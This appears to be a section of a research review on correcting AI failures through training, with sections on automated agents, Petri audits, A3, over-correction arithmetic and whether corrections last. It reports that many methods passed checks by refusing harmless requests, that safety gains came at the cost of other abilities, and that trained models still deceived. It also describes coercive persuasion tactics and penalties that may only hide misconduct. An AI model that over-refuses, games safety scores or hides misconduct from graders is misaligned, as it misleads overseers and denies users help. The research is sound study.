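They also ran Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios and holds a conversation with the model under test. A judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The chosen methods improved the score for almost every failure and conversation length, but by very different amounts. In three-turn conversations, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to the safest score. The score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7,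 or 28% of the way, although the same search had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. Scoring the worst moment is a harsher test than averaging over questions, but the trained model still often deceived in new scenarios.

Higher benchmark scores also no longer predicted safer conversations. On deception, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 on the audit, about the same as the top-ranked method. One of the lowest-ranked methods scored 8.1, worse than no training.

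Optimising for a single benchmark gave much less reliable results. One team of agents worked only on the Open Prompt Injection benchmark, where its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). The paper's main text presents this as a failure to generalise, but Chen and colleagues also show that the method closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the benchmark they had held out to test generalisation. A developer who checked only InjecAgent would have judged the method a success, so one held-out benchmark is weak evidence that a correction holds in general.

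In a larger version of the experiment, three teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

### Lost abilities and needless refusals

The agents' methods also had to pass a check on general ability, made up of 300 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. A method failed only if the uncertainty range around its score lay entirely below the original model's. With so few questions, a method's score could fall by about 11 points and the method would still pass.

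The winning methods seem to have used some of this allowance. IFEval scores fell for all ten, and five of them dropped by between 9.5 and 12.0 points. The method against reward hacking, which closed 96% of the gap, also lowered the model's GSM8K score by 10 points. No single drop was large enough to fail the check, but chance is unlikely to explain why IFEval scores fell for all ten. Selecting for the highest safety score will tend to favour methods that lower performance elsewhere as far as the rules allow.

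Refusing more requests is an especially easy way to look safe. When agents optimised for HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, the methods that failed a check on harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. One rejected model answered only 6% of the harmless requests.

The same thing happened when agents trained a model with 32 billion parameters against ten failures at once. The best method that passed every check had a combined safety score of 21.6 out of 100. Another method scored 48.0 and was safer on nine of the ten failures, but it failed a check because it refused too many reasonable requests. Of the 73 methods that failed a check, 69 had this fault.

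### The Claude Opus 4.8 checkpoint

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could help align a stronger one. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial training on alignment data but little of Anthropic's later alignment training. A remedy for one failure can worsen another, as some consistency training did with sycophancy, so Sonnet had to reduce all ten failures together without making any significantly worse.

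In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. Sonnet could create data but couldn't change the training method, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of penalising mistakes. It does suggest that a small set of well-chosen examples can substantially improve a strong model.

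Anthropic calls the winning solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That comparison overstates the small dataset's advantage, because Sonnet chose the examples by their effect on the same audit that supplied the final score, whereas production training must address many problems that the audit didn't measure. The study also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

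### A3

The agents in these experiments started from a named failure and a set of benchmarks. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an earlier system, A3, that starts from one bad answer, looks for related failures, and then trains the model not to produce them.

A3 proposes explanations of what triggered the bad answer. Each explanation describes a category of prompts, for which A3 writes 20 harmful prompts and 20 harmless counterparts. It then measures how often the model fails on the harmful prompts and is needlessly defensive on the harmless ones. A3 uses these results to propose new explanations, each with at most two changes from an earlier one. After ten rounds, it has several dozen categories. It reserves about a tenth of them for testing, chosen to differ from the rest.

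This kind of deliberate search makes rare faults appear more often in the samples. A3 then applies supervised fine-tuning on desired answers to the prompts, rather than using the failures it finds as negative examples. After each attempt, it adjusts the mixture of harmful prompts, harmless prompts and ordinary training data.

The harmless prompts are especially important for sycophancy. In the harmful conversations, a user rejects a correct answer, and the model should keep to it. In the harmless ones, the user rightly objects to a wrong first answer, so a model that learned only to resist objections would fail.

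A3 reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's rate of sycophancy on the held-back categories to 5.3%, with needless resistance in 1.1% of harmless cases. On an existing sycophancy benchmark, the rate fell only from 68.0% to 42.0%, while scores on two tests of general knowledge hardly changed. The two sycophancy rates measure somewhat different things, but the gap suggests that categories invented by the same system are an easier test than a benchmark built by other people.

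Zhang and colleagues also compared A3 with a simpler use of the model's failures. They generated ten times as many jailbreak prompts as they needed, kept the 10% that drew the worst answers, rewrote those answers and trained the model on them. The model still failed on 12.7% of the held-back jailbreaks, against a target of 5%, so finding the worst failures was not enough, though A3 also had the advantage of adjusting the training mixture.

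Results were weaker on Llama-3.1-8B, which lost other abilities easily. A3's training mixture had to be 85% ordinary data, and the rate of sycophancy fell by only a little over two percentage points.

### From corrected answers to dispositions

A developer who corrects a few thousand sycophantic answers wants to change the model's tendency to give in across many kinds of situation, but the corrections alone don't guarantee this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, so the rules "get the coin" and "go to that place" earned the same reward. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

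*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) reports a similar problem with corrections. The researchers gave a model the false belief that "at most 9" means below 9, then trained it on counting tasks where this belief gave the wrong answer. Every task contained a number equal to the limit, so every correction raised the count to include it.

In the list 7, 1, 9, 13, 7, four numbers are at most 9, but a model that falsely believes "at most 9" excludes 9 will count three. It can reach four by including the 9, or by wrongly including the 13. If the list is 7, 1, 13, 7, the right count is three, but a model that has learned to include the next number up will answer four. The trained models did learn to overcount in this way, making more errors on lists that did not contain the limit itself as they improved on the corrected tasks. In 11% of the training explanations that the researchers could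 analyse, the model listed a number above the limit and still arrived at the right total, so the grader accepted the faulty reasoning.

The training in that study reinforced right answers, but penalising wrong answers on only those tasks would leave the same ambiguity. The remedy is to include cases where the old behaviour was right. The best deception method does this by pairing each false statement with a true one in an otherwise identical prompt, so the model can't succeed by contradicting every statement. A3's harmless conversations serve the same purpose, and 55% of the agents' 1,601 methods used some form of matched pair.

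What the model learned earlier also affects how it generalises. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed different descriptions of how an AI should behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models adopted different values. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that training on the reason for a behaviour, which a bare negative example does not give, can make the behaviour generalise better than training on examples alone.

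Some evidence suggests that corrections can address a cause shared by several failures. In 2025, OpenAI studied a model with emergent misalignment and found an internal pattern that became more active when the misbehaviour appeared. Directly weakening the pattern made the model better aligned. Training on correct information could also move the model back towards helpful behaviour. But narrow training had created this fault, so it may be easier to reverse than one that developed over a whole course of training.

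### How far to correct

If a correction carries over only partly to new situations, it can make sense to correct too far in the situations that training covers. A simple calculation shows when. Let a model's excess tendency to agree with users be 1 in every situation, where 0 is ideal and a negative number means that it contradicts them too readily. Training lowers the tendency by c in the trained situations and by g × c elsewhere, so g measures how well the correction generalises. If a share w of the model's use falls in trained situations, and the harm grows with the square of the error, the total harm is

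w(1 − c)² + (1 − w)(1 − gc)²

It is smallest when

c = [w + (1 − w)g] / [w + (1 − w)g²]

The table gives the best correction when half of the model's use falls in trained situations.

| Generalisation, g | Best correction, c | Remaining tendency, trained situations | Remaining tendency, other situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

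Over-correction is best when the correction generalises only partly. With g at 0.5, the developer accepts a model that is slightly too contrary in trained situations so that it is less sycophantic elsewhere. If only a tenth of the model's use falls in trained situations, the best correction rises to about 1.7. When g is 0, further correction has no effect outside the trained situations. When g is negative, correction does harm elsewhere, so the developer should stop short of full correction.

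The developer usually doesn't know g. The best correction then depends on the average of g and the average of g² over the possible cases, and over-correction helps only if the first is larger. Suppose g is equally likely to be 1 or 0. Both averages are 0.5, so the best correction is exactly 1, whereas if g were known to be 0.5, it would be 1.2. A wider spread around the same average would lower the best correction below 1.

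The value of g varied widely for the prompt-injection method trained on one benchmark. Dividing its effect on each of the other three benchmarks by its effect on the first gives about 0.98, 0.03 and −0.17. The average of these values is 0.28, but the average of their squares is 0.33, so over-correction would not have helped. Varied tests before and during training are therefore useful for deciding how strongly to correct the model, as well as for judging the result.

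The calculation weights errors in both directions equally. When one error is much worse than the other, a developer may reasonably correct further against it. For example, helping with a dangerous request is much worse than needlessly refusing a safe one.

### Whether corrections last

Later training can also weaken a correction. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studies small Qwen models that learned to persuade another model. Training them first to imitate acceptable persuasion reduced coercive and misleading tactics, but the improvement was fragile once reinforcement learning rewarded only successful persuasion. Penalising the tactics directly during reinforcement learning reduced them substantially, including in two settings not used in training, a house showing and nutrition advice. The penalties worked better against coercion than against distorting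 the facts.

The reward for persuasion kept pushing the model back towards the bad tactics. Good examples at the start of training could not counter that push, but the penalty could, because it applied to the model's current behaviour for as long as the push continued. The penalty covered only the tactics that the grader checked for, though, and penalising detected misconduct can leave it in place in other settings or make it harder to see.

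Good performance in conversation is also limited evidence of how a model will behave when it acts through tools. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that alignment training relies on two separate assumptions: that good behaviour will carry over to real situations, and that it will carry over when the model is connected to tools and other software. A developer could test both by running the corrected model as an agent on tasks unlike those in training, and repeating the tests after any further reinforcement learning.
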